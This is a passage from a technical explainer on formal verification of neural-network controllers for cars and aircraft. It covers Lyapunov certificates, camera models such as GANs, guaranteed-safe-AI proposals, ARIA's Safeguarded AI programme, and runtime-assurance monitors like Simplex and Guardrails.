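V works like stored energy that shrinks by at least a fixed share κ at every step. In the example, V(x) = x² satisfies this with κ = 0.75, because V(x′) = 0.25x². The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system settles. A larger region means the controller can recover from a larger disturbance.

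### Training the certificate with the controller

V and B are harder to guess for a real vehicle with a network as its controller. Researchers therefore use a second network as the certificate and train the two networks together. The loss function penalises states where a condition fails. A search looks for more such states, and the training program adds them to its data.

Training gives no guarantee, because it covers only a finite number of states. The verifier therefore treats the controller, the plant's equations and the certificate as one large function, and tries to prove the conditions for every state in a box. The proof needs only one pass around the control loop, so errors can't build up over time as they do in reachability analysis. It also doesn't depend on how the certificate was found.

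The box causes a complication. V may decrease everywhere inside the box while the system still leaves it, and the proof doesn't cover what happens outside. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove, for every x in the box, that

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases as required and x′ is still in the box.

States where V is below the chosen limit ρ then stay below it and move towards the target.

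Training can also use the verifier's bounds directly. Kranzlmüller and colleagues train a barrier certificate with a loss computed from sets of states instead of single points. If this loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold, so no separate verification is needed.

### How large the systems are

A 2025 study by some of the same researchers shows how quickly this gets harder. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for nine kinds of system and checked them as rigorously as they could:

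| System | States | Strongest result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small systems | 2 | Proof that the system settles very close to the target | 3–4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that the drone never leaves a certain set of states | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated flights, all of which settled | No proof |

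For the small systems, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, an SMT solver that most earlier work relied on. But the proof for the six-state drone doesn't show that the drone ever reaches its target. Every simulated flight of the 12-state drone succeeded, but the search still found states where the Lyapunov conditions failed, so the problem may be with the certificate rather than the controller.

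Other recent work has similar limits. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves stability for a three-state system, an iron ball held up by a magnet. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) handles systems with randomness and reaches five dimensions with its bound-based training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls formal verification in high dimensions an open challenge throughout the field.

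Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a much larger system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 states. Their method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that increasing any state or input never decreases a later state. For instance, if more cars enter a road network now, there will be at least as many on its roads later. The unsafe states must also be those where values are too high. Under these conditions, the worst cases lie at the corners of a region, so the method can check a few points instead of the whole region. An aircraft that must avoid turning into traffic on both its left and its right does not meet these conditions. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which may extend the method, but their result does not show that certificates can handle 13,659 states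 in general.

Language models have also started to propose certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a certificate as an ordinary formula, along with a controller if the problem needs one, and SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean then check it. This solved 81 of 105 problems, including 22 for which the SMT solvers alone were not enough. The controllers are short formulas that a person can read, and where one controls the system well enough, an engineer might not need a network. Cao and colleagues also point out that results in this field can look better than they are because researchers have mostly chosen low-dimensional test problems that suit their solvers.

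### When the plant model is wrong

All these proofs assume that the plant equations are correct. In two of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, a small change is enough to reverse the result.

In the single pendulum benchmark, four tools analyse the same network and pendulum. Three assume that the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and they prove that the pendulum is within its limits from half a second onwards. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum comes within its limits too late.

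The vertical collision-avoidance benchmark includes a pilot, who can respond to an advisory with a range of accelerations. With a starting vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the tools prove that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle of the range, but the aircraft collide if the pilot always picks the worst value. Boeing made the same kind of plant-model assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS, which had no neural network.

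Closed-loop proofs about hand-designed controllers depend on the plant model just as much. With a simple controller, though, an engineer can often calculate how wrong the equations may be. Suppose that the actuator in the small example is stronger or weaker than expected by a factor b. Then

x′ = x + bu = (1 − 0.5b)x

and the state still settles for any b between 0 and 4. The engineer can see this from a single number, the gain of 0.5. Control engineers routinely calculate such margins, although for an aircraft the simplest methods are reliable only near the flight condition for which they made the calculation.

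A network has no single gain from which to read a margin, so the margin has to be proved. Li and colleagues do this by adding a disturbance w to the plant's equations and checking the conditions for every state and every w up to some limit. If the small example becomes x′ = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, a state in [−1, 1] still moves to within ±0.6. This covers any model error no larger than the disturbance. But each disturbance adds an input for the verifier to split on, and verification is already difficult with six states. Sheikhi and Bak propose tests of this kind for ACAS Xu, with position errors of 100 feet, weak turns of 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

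Training in simulation adds a risk because the training program searches for the commands that score best on the model, and it can find some that work only because the model is wrong. A certificate trained and checked on the same model would not reveal this. A human designer can also rely on a wrong model, but is less likely to find a strange command that exploits its errors.

Sometimes the plant model is a network too. Ladner and colleagues explain that the VNN-COMP benchmark on the stability of a small drone controller replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN's proofs on this benchmark are therefore about the imitation network. For the proofs to apply to the original equations, someone would have to bound the network's error and include it as a disturbance. Someone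 would also have to fly the drone and measure how far its motion departs from the equations before applying the proofs to it, as they would for a controller designed by hand.

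## Controllers whose requirements cannot be written as formulas

An engineer can write down the starting set for an ACAS Xu proof because each of the network's five inputs is a physical quantity. For example, "the intruder is distant" becomes ρ ≥ 55,948. Many learned controllers receive camera images instead. Even a 32 × 32-pixel colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and each number is the brightness of one colour at one point, not a distance or a speed.

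### Requirements about the street, inputs made of pixels

"Brake if a pedestrian is ahead" is easy to state about the world. Let "pedestrian" be true when a person is in the car's path, and let d be the distance to that person in metres. The property could then be

H((pedestrian ∧ d < 30) ⇒ brake)

To check a network against this requirement, a verifier needs it expressed in terms of the network's inputs, as the set X of all images that show a pedestrian less than 30 metres away. Nobody knows how to write that set as a formula. The brightness of a pixel depends on the pedestrian's coat, the sun and the background, and many pixels change at once if the pedestrian takes one step to the left. An exact formula for X could itself be used in the car to detect pedestrians within 30 metres, so the network would hardly be needed.

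The same problem arises in aviation with TaxiNet, a research neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway using camera images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. This requirement is precise, but it restricts the aircraft's position on the runway, whereas the network's input is pixels.

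Developers therefore specify such networks with labelled examples. There are about 10³⁰⁸ possible 8 × 16 greyscale images with 256 shades per pixel. Most are meaningless noise, but no formula separates the noise from images of runways, and 10,000 labels give the right answer for only 10,000 images. Local robustness extends each label to a small neighbourhood around its image, but this doesn't help much because a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels. A neighbourhood in which those pixels can change freely includes images without the pedestrian, for which "brake" is no longer the right answer.

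An engineer could also use a second network to determine whether "pedestrian" is true. The proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and would not cover any pedestrian the second network missed.

### A camera model inside the proof

In the TaxiNet studies, a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B films the runway while the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. From each image, the network estimates p, the distance from the centreline, and θ, the error in heading. A handwritten rule then sets the steering:

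steering angle = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

The hats mark estimates. The plant's equations give the next p and θ from the steering angle, so the only part missing from the closed-loop model is what the camera sees at a given p and θ. Some earlier proofs calculated this from exact geometry, but *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that complicated real scenes often have no exact mapping from p and θ to the image.

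They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Here the generator G takes p, θ and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, which account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Feeding its output into TaxiNet gives one combined network:

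(p̂, θ̂) = TaxiNet(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

This network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and two of those inputs are the quantities in the requirement. An ordinary network verifier can handle it.

The team trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and then trained a smaller network to copy it, because the verifier could not handle the original. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the images were also reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. For the proof, the team divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway, except when it starts near the edge and points outwards, where the analysis is inconclusive. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of states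 it can reach shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it assumes that the real camera never produces any others. Katz, Corso and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make. One of their small generators did badly because it had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline's dashes. A proof with that generator would not have covered an aircraft passing a dash. The team also narrowed the range of z₁ and z₂ after the first verification results, because extreme values gave strange images, so they set part of the assumption after verification had begun. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work.

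### From the runway to emergency braking

A harder benchmark involves a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, with a camera as its only way of judging the distance. The controller runs 20 times a second. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, compare their results with the earlier ones:

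| Camera model | Analysis by | Proved | Refuted | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In most of the refuted cells, no controller could stop the car in time. With the benchmark's constants, full braking slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs almost 57 metres to stop. Stopping in time is impossible from about 32 percent of the starting region.

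The world model in the last row is a network that generates an image of the scene from the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. An engineer can therefore at least say which conditions the proof covers, whereas a range of GAN inputs such as "z between −0.8 and 0.8" corresponds to no particular weather. The analysis lets the conditions change freely at every step, which is safe because it covers every realistic way they could change, but it also includes impossible changes, such as lighting that flickers from one step to the next.

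Only the GAN has a complete result, but it is much less accurate than the other camera model in the table. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical images, its images score 0.449 against held-out camera frames. Akinwande and colleagues found that it reproduces the average brightness but not the structure of the scene. The colour world model scores 0.823, but 1,822 cells have not yet been analysed. The team estimates that a full run would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Both models imitate a driving simulator's 32 × 32 images, and no formal guarantee relates either model's output to images from a real camera.

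### Contracts on the error

A proof can also omit the images and assume a limit on the error in the estimates, which researchers call a perception contract. For example, the controller for the earlier plant x′ = x + u might receive only an estimate x̂ and command u = −0.5x̂. Under a contract that keeps x̂ within 0.2 of x, the error shifts the next state by at most 0.1. The error therefore acts like the disturbance w in the plant's equations, and the same proof works for any perception network that satisfies the contract. Researchers have used such contracts, built from data, to prove that a car stays in its lane. But according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the perception software and its surroundings are so complex that researchers rely on tests with recorded data to show that the software satisfies the contract.

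Tests can only put an upper bound on the probability that a contract is violated. If 10,000 independent images produce no violation, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 images in 10,000 violate it. An emergency stop lasting 238 steps then has up to a 7 percent chance of including a violation, and this bound also holds only with 95 percent confidence. A violation need not cause a crash, but the proof no longer rules out a crash.

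*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) develops nested guarantees for vision-based systems. It builds a model that assigns each step a range of probabilities, verifies that model, and then validates it in the environment where the system will operate. Validation is needed because 10,000 images from a dry summer cannot establish a bound that holds in snow.

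Each way of representing the camera replaces the missing formula with an assumption:

| The proof represents the camera by | It assumes that |
|---|---|
| Exact geometry | The scene contains only what the geometry describes |
| A GAN | The camera never produces an image that the generator cannot |
| A world model with one image per state | Nothing but the vehicle's state affects the image |
| A world model with physical conditions | The chosen conditions account for all the variation |
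| A perception contract | The error stays within the limit wherever the vehicle goes |

### Models that follow spoken or written instructions

TaxiNet and the braking controller both estimate a distance before they act. An end-to-end model turns images directly into commands, so it has no estimate that a contract could limit. Some end-to-end models for driving and robotics also take instructions in ordinary language, such as "bring me the cup".

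A camera model could still work in principle, but it would have to render every kitchen or street the controller might encounter. Size is another obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues tried three perception networks on the braking problem, with a budget of 10 GPU-hours each. They proved 120 cells with a network of 98,000 weights, but only 10 with a network of 1.73 million weights that used the attention mechanism common in language models. The larger network was harder to verify even though it estimated distances more than twice as accurately. Language-instructed models commonly have billions of weights.

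The instruction is also an input, and it changes which behavior is correct. The single property φ₁ applies to all 45 ACAS Xu networks, but a household robot would need a property for every sentence its owner might say, in every home. Engineers can still write some requirements that hold for all instructions, such as "No joint exceeds this torque", which refers to a number the robot can measure. "The arm moves slowly near a person" is just as reasonable, but "near a person" raises the pedestrian problem again.

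### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to bring open-ended systems of this kind under formal guarantees. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers may miss a failure that a user or an attacker later finds. Their proposal has three parts, and each has a close relative in Simulink:

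| Part | What it does | Simulink relative | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world | Plant model | Every future effect relevant to safety, including effects on people, and uncertainty about the model itself |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Property | Limits on risk that society should ideally choose by deliberation |
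| Verifier | Produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model | Design Verifier | Bounds on the probability of failure where an outright proof is impossible |

The paper ranks the options for world models, specifications and verifiers by level. World models range from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 is no world model, Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, Level 3 is a model that experts have fully audited, and Level 5 consists of statements that hold in every possible world. Specifications range from Level 0 to Level 7. Level 2 is ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets, Level 3 is a set of handwritten formulas for limited properties, and Level 7 is a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from Level 0 to Level 10, and Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure.

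The cruise control's brake property would be at Level 3 as a specification, and a sound proof of it would be at Level 9 as verification. The TaxiNet proof also reaches about Level 9 as verification, but its generator is a trained black box, so it belongs at about Level 1 as a world model. Better proof tools would not raise the generator's level.

Some of the paper's examples are closer than others to something an engineer could check. For a self-driving car, it suggests a "rulebook" of formal rules ranked by priority, a set of driving scenarios with models of other road users, and a backup system with fewer rules for conditions outside those scenarios. For a household robot, the specification asks for diverse household tasks, adaptation to each person's needs, and no harm to humans. These requirements are still in ordinary language, and most of the difficulty is in turning them into formulas.

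### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that no model of human behaviour is likely to be both accurate and understandable. They reply that the world model can allow a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and the system can be required to be safe for all of them. Design Verifier does the same when it leaves an input free.

This works only if the set is small enough to leave the controller a safe option. A pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road at any moment. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7.93 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so if it had to be safe against every possible step, it would have to slow down for everyone near the kerb. ACAS Xu has the same difficulty with a faster intruder that steers towards the ownship. To let the car drive normally, someone has to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely, and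 that judgement becomes an assumption of the proof.

A broader objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough at all. The paper gives three replies:

- The guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible by the time such systems exist.
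- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The formula in the first reply is correct, but it requires a very small ε. A controller that runs 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps in an hour, so a 99 percent guarantee for that hour requires an ε of about 1 in 7 million. Somebody has to justify that number with evidence about the real world, which again means testing. The second reply concerns future systems and gives a carmaker nothing to use today. A model accurate enough for an AI system to plan with may also be one that no person can audit, a trade-off the paper acknowledges for models of people. The third reply is the most convincing, because regulators and engineers can challenge an explicit assumption. It supports writing world models down, but it doesn't show that a proof based on them is strong enough to rely on.

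Learned world models could cover far more situations than people can describe by hand. But a model can predict nearly every frame correctly and still be wrong when a child runs into the road. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that tools can analyse formally and whose errors developers can measure, but the paper is mostly a research agenda.

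The paper concedes that specifications are also hard to write. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and a measurable substitute may stop matching the real goal once a capable system optimises for it. The paper argues that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, and it recommends starting with narrow cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

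### What the Safeguarded AI programme has delivered

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, applied the proposal in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

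ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its machine-learning strand because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that a dedicated team no longer seemed worth funding. The programme also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity, according to its main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to proof and modelling tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

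So far the results are mainly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theory projects, some finished and some active, that together are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and certificates. None of this is yet a physical system running under the kind of guarantee the original plan described, though the programme has until the end of 2027.

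ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to any failure of the method. Still, the new target is much easier to specify. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall, whose inputs are packets with a documented format. Ammann also notes a precedent, an earlier American programme that included a helicopter with people on board and in which verified software components withstood sustained attack.

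### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. The same skill should help find the stronger properties and barrier functions that proofs about controllers need, so fewer properties should end as "undecided". People would have to trust only the program that checks the proofs, not the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate the length of this program at a few hundred lines of code.

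Reducing the computation needed to search for a proof does not ensure that the property being proved is the right one. Kind 2 took less than a second to prove the version of the Beaver autopilot's requirement that omitted the 30-degree limit. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes automatic, and part of the programme now studies how people can audit them.

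AI can help with writing specifications too. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one case in which early AI review of the specification cut development time to about a sixth and led to a correct simulation on the first attempt. But when the specification grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes left parts of it out of the code. In *Specula* (2026), AI agents write specifications of existing system software and check them without human help.

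Automation also creates new ways to prove the wrong property. *AI for software engineering* (2025) warns that AI systems can hallucinate specifications as well as code. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) generates a program and its specification together from the same description, which makes the proof easier to find. But if the AI misreads the brake requirement as covering only the first instant, both could contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed.

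A proof about a specification may not hold for the program either. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, describes banking software for which people review and prove a short specification while an AI system generates the code. When the project added recurring transfers, the code grew substantially, but the central property and its proof did not. Farchi states that the proofs do not show that the code follows the specification. That gap would be serious in a vehicle, though making proofs easier to produce could help close it.

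Checking whether a specification matches what people meant is harder to automate. *AuXSpec* (2026) points out that developers can easily train AI systems to write code by using test cases, but have no equally direct way to train them to write specifications for a proof assistant. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) favours turning sentences into executable contracts, so that the contracts can be used in tests as well as proofs.

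Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the brake, an engineer might have to decide whether the throttle may return after the first tenth of a second when the driver holds the pedal down for two seconds. The answer rules out one reading of the requirement for every run of the controller. For the pedestrian, the cases might include a person on a scooter, a child half hidden by a van, or a life-size figure on the side of a bus. Answers about these cases are useful, but each one labels a single example, so someone still has to decide about the next image.

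## Keeping the proof in readable software around or instead of the network

An engineer who cannot prove anything useful about a network may still be able to prove something about the system that contains it. One option is to surround the network with ordinary software that overrides its dangerous commands. Another is to build a readable program that imitates the trained network and run that program in the vehicle instead. Either way, the proof is about software that people can read and tools like Design Verifier can analyse.

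### Overruling the network in time

The usual way to surround an untrusted controller is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- The untrusted controller, here the network, normally controls the vehicle.
- A simpler backup controller can bring the vehicle to safety.
- A runtime monitor checks at every step whether the backup could still do so after one more step under the network.
- A switch passes on the network's command if the check succeeds and the backup's command if it fails.

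The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, gives the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system as an example. Its monitor supervises the pilot, who may black out in a hard turn, and its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. Suppose a network drives a car at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup is full braking at 5 m/s². The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and between two checks the network could at worst accelerate at 2 m/s². If the network keeps control for one more step, then in the worst case

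- the car covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m,
- its speed rises to 10.2 m/s, and
- it then needs 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 m to stop.

The network may therefore keep control only if at least 11.4 m remain. For a speed v, worst-case acceleration a, braking b and time step T, the remaining distance d has to satisfy

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The safety proof is a short induction. The car starts with enough room to brake. If the inequality holds, the car will still have enough room at the next check, whatever the network does until then. If the inequality fails, the backup brakes at once, and the previous check ensures that the car has room to stop. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it covers a network of any size, including one with random weights.

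| Part | What the engineer has to show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measurements are accurate to within a stated error | Distance and speed are correct |
| Monitor | It acts before the last moment at which the backup can recover | It uses the inequality, with correct values for a and b |
| Switch | It passes on the backup's command whenever the monitor demands it | No command from the network can block the brakes |
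| Backup | It keeps the vehicle safe from every state in which it may take over | Full braking stops the car before the obstacle |
| Timing | Checking, switching and acting finish in the time allowed | Everything happens within 0.1 seconds |

The engineer does not have to show that the network's commands are good, link its weights to requirements or measure its neuron coverage. The proof still holds after the network is retrained.

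Design Verifier is well suited to the switch. If g(v) is the distance that the monitor requires at speed v, the property is

H(d < g(v) ⇒ u = full braking)

The tool can stub the network, because this property has to hold for every possible output. The only difficulty is the squared speed, because the tool does not support multiplying two floating-point signals. An engineer can replace the square with straight lines that never fall below it. For example, if w is the speed v + aT, then 21w − 110 is at least w² for w between 10 and 11. Using this line adds at most 2.5 cm to the required distance.

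### Gentler corrections and unproved backups

In the original Simplex, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and uses the interventions to retrain the network while the system operates. Retraining would normally invalidate any earlier proof about the network, but the safety argument here does not rely on one.

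Proving the backup safe in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. A program checks only the backup's plan from the present state, not its behaviour in every state. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle can carry out the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a network too. In a simulated group of F-16s, this arrangement provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

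Switching fully to the backup is often more drastic than necessary. A shield changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. For ACAS Xu, a shield could rule out the advisories that lead towards a collision and let the network choose among the others.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a blend for the same purpose. Their system, Guardrails, simulates the backup manoeuvre from the vehicle's present state x and computes the smallest safety margin along the way:

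h_I(x) = min{ h_b(state after T seconds), smallest h during those T seconds }

Here h is the margin to the limit, such as the height above a minimum altitude, and T is now the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The function h_b is zero or positive only in a small set of states that the backup can stay in indefinitely, such as level flight. If h_I is zero or positive, the backup can still recover. Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

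command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot or network has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1.

### A standard for monitors

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns this architecture into requirements for unmanned aircraft. It applies to "complex functions", meaning functions that have not gone through accepted aviation processes such as DO-178C. Machine learning is one example. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment, but the complex function need not. An input manager must also check that sensor data are in range and consistent with each other before the monitor or backup uses them.

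The standard separates the limit the vehicle must never cross from the threshold at which the backup takes over. In the braking example, the limit is the obstacle and the threshold is 11.4 m before it. The vehicle may cross the threshold in normal operation, but the whole arrangement has failed if it crosses the limit.

Designers also have to work out the system's coverage, the set of states in which they have shown that it works. If D_M contains the states in which some monitor detects misbehaviour, and D_R those in which some backup keeps the vehicle safe, then

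coverage = D_M ∩ D_R

The symbol ∩ means that a state must be in both sets. If the car's radar detects only metal objects and its backup assumes a dry road, the coverage is metal obstacles on dry roads. The standard forbids using the system outside that coverage.

Designers must also account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If the car's sensors, computer and brakes took 0.3 seconds in all, the threshold would rise from 11.4 to 14.3 m. The standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing "chattering", which is rapid switching between the network and the backup. It also advises against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function. Such a monitor may keep a car safe but stop it too often for practical use.

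This approach appeals to manufacturers partly because they can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Logan (2025), writing for Shield AI, describes a project to give the company's AI flight software a system of several monitors that complies with the standard.

The ACAS Xu model that MathWorks released with R2026a includes a much simpler check, a subsystem called CheckWithinODD that rejects the networks' predictions when the inputs are outside the operational design domain. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, so the subsystem checks only the distance between them. If speeds could vary, it would have to check them too. When it rejects a prediction, the ownship keeps following its planned route, which is reasonable while the other aircraft is far away.

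This subsystem checks the distance between the aircraft but not the network's commands. The collisions that Bak and Tran found happen within the range where ACAS Xu is active, so a distance check would not have stopped the commands that led to them. A full Simplex monitor would also have to predict where each command would take the aircraft.

### Trials on the runway and in the air

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace with a taxiing aircraft. As with TaxiNet, a network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from camera images. Three monitors estimate the same quantity without a network:

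| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate | When both others are unavailable |

The system uses the best estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. The "slow" command helps because braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so an aircraft at half the speed needs a quarter of the distance to stop. Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The software that selects the monitor and chooses the command came from formal specifications, with a proof that it meets them.

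The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One network, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it fails.

Collins later built a similar system for avoiding other aircraft. In this system, a network and a conventional planner each propose a route (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The software predicts where each route would lead and where the other aircraft will go, and then selects a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Cofer also reports that a proof tool found a fault in a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which did not turn away from an approaching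 aircraft already at the minimum distance. Proofs about a network can therefore be useful even with a monitor, since they show where the monitor is likely to be needed.

The best flight results come from Guardrails. Singletary and colleagues installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. Fourteen successes are too few to show that failures are rare, but they suggest the aircraft behaved enough like the model for the method to work. The tests involved only a human pilot. Guardrails would calculate the safety margin the same way for a network, but a network might issue patterns of commands that no pilot would.

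AI systems do fly such aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the X-62 made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights under AI control. In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced tests of an AI agent on another converted F-16 with a "human on the loop", a person who supervises and can intervene. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the backup, but it is hard to prove anything about how a person will behave, as Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS showed. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combined trained networks with runtime assurance on small drones that stood in for spacecraft.

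### Where a monitor cannot help

The braking monitor relies on the car braking at 5 m/s². If the road is icy and the brakes manage only 2 m/s², the backup takes over with 11.4 m left, and the car still hits the obstacle at 7.4 m/s. The monitor worked as designed and its proof is correct, but the plant model's braking figure was too high for the icy road.

An engineer could allow for this by assuming the road is always icy. The threshold at 10 m/s would then be 27 m. A gentle stop from that speed at 3 m/s² takes less than 17 m, so on dry roads the monitor would interrupt safe, ordinary stops, and most of the network's benefit would be lost. Measuring the road's grip would help, but the proof would then have to cover the measurement too.

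Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Like a monitor, MCAS automatically overrode the pilots in response to a sensor reading, and on both accident flights that reading was false. A monitor that can override the controller needs at least as much protection from bad data as the controller does.

Sensing is the most serious limitation for controllers that use cameras. The inequality depends on d, the distance to the obstacle. If a car can find pedestrians only with a network, the monitor needs a network too, and nobody knows how to write the proof that this second network needs. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they could, because GPS gives the aircraft's position without a camera, but no database contains the positions of pedestrians.

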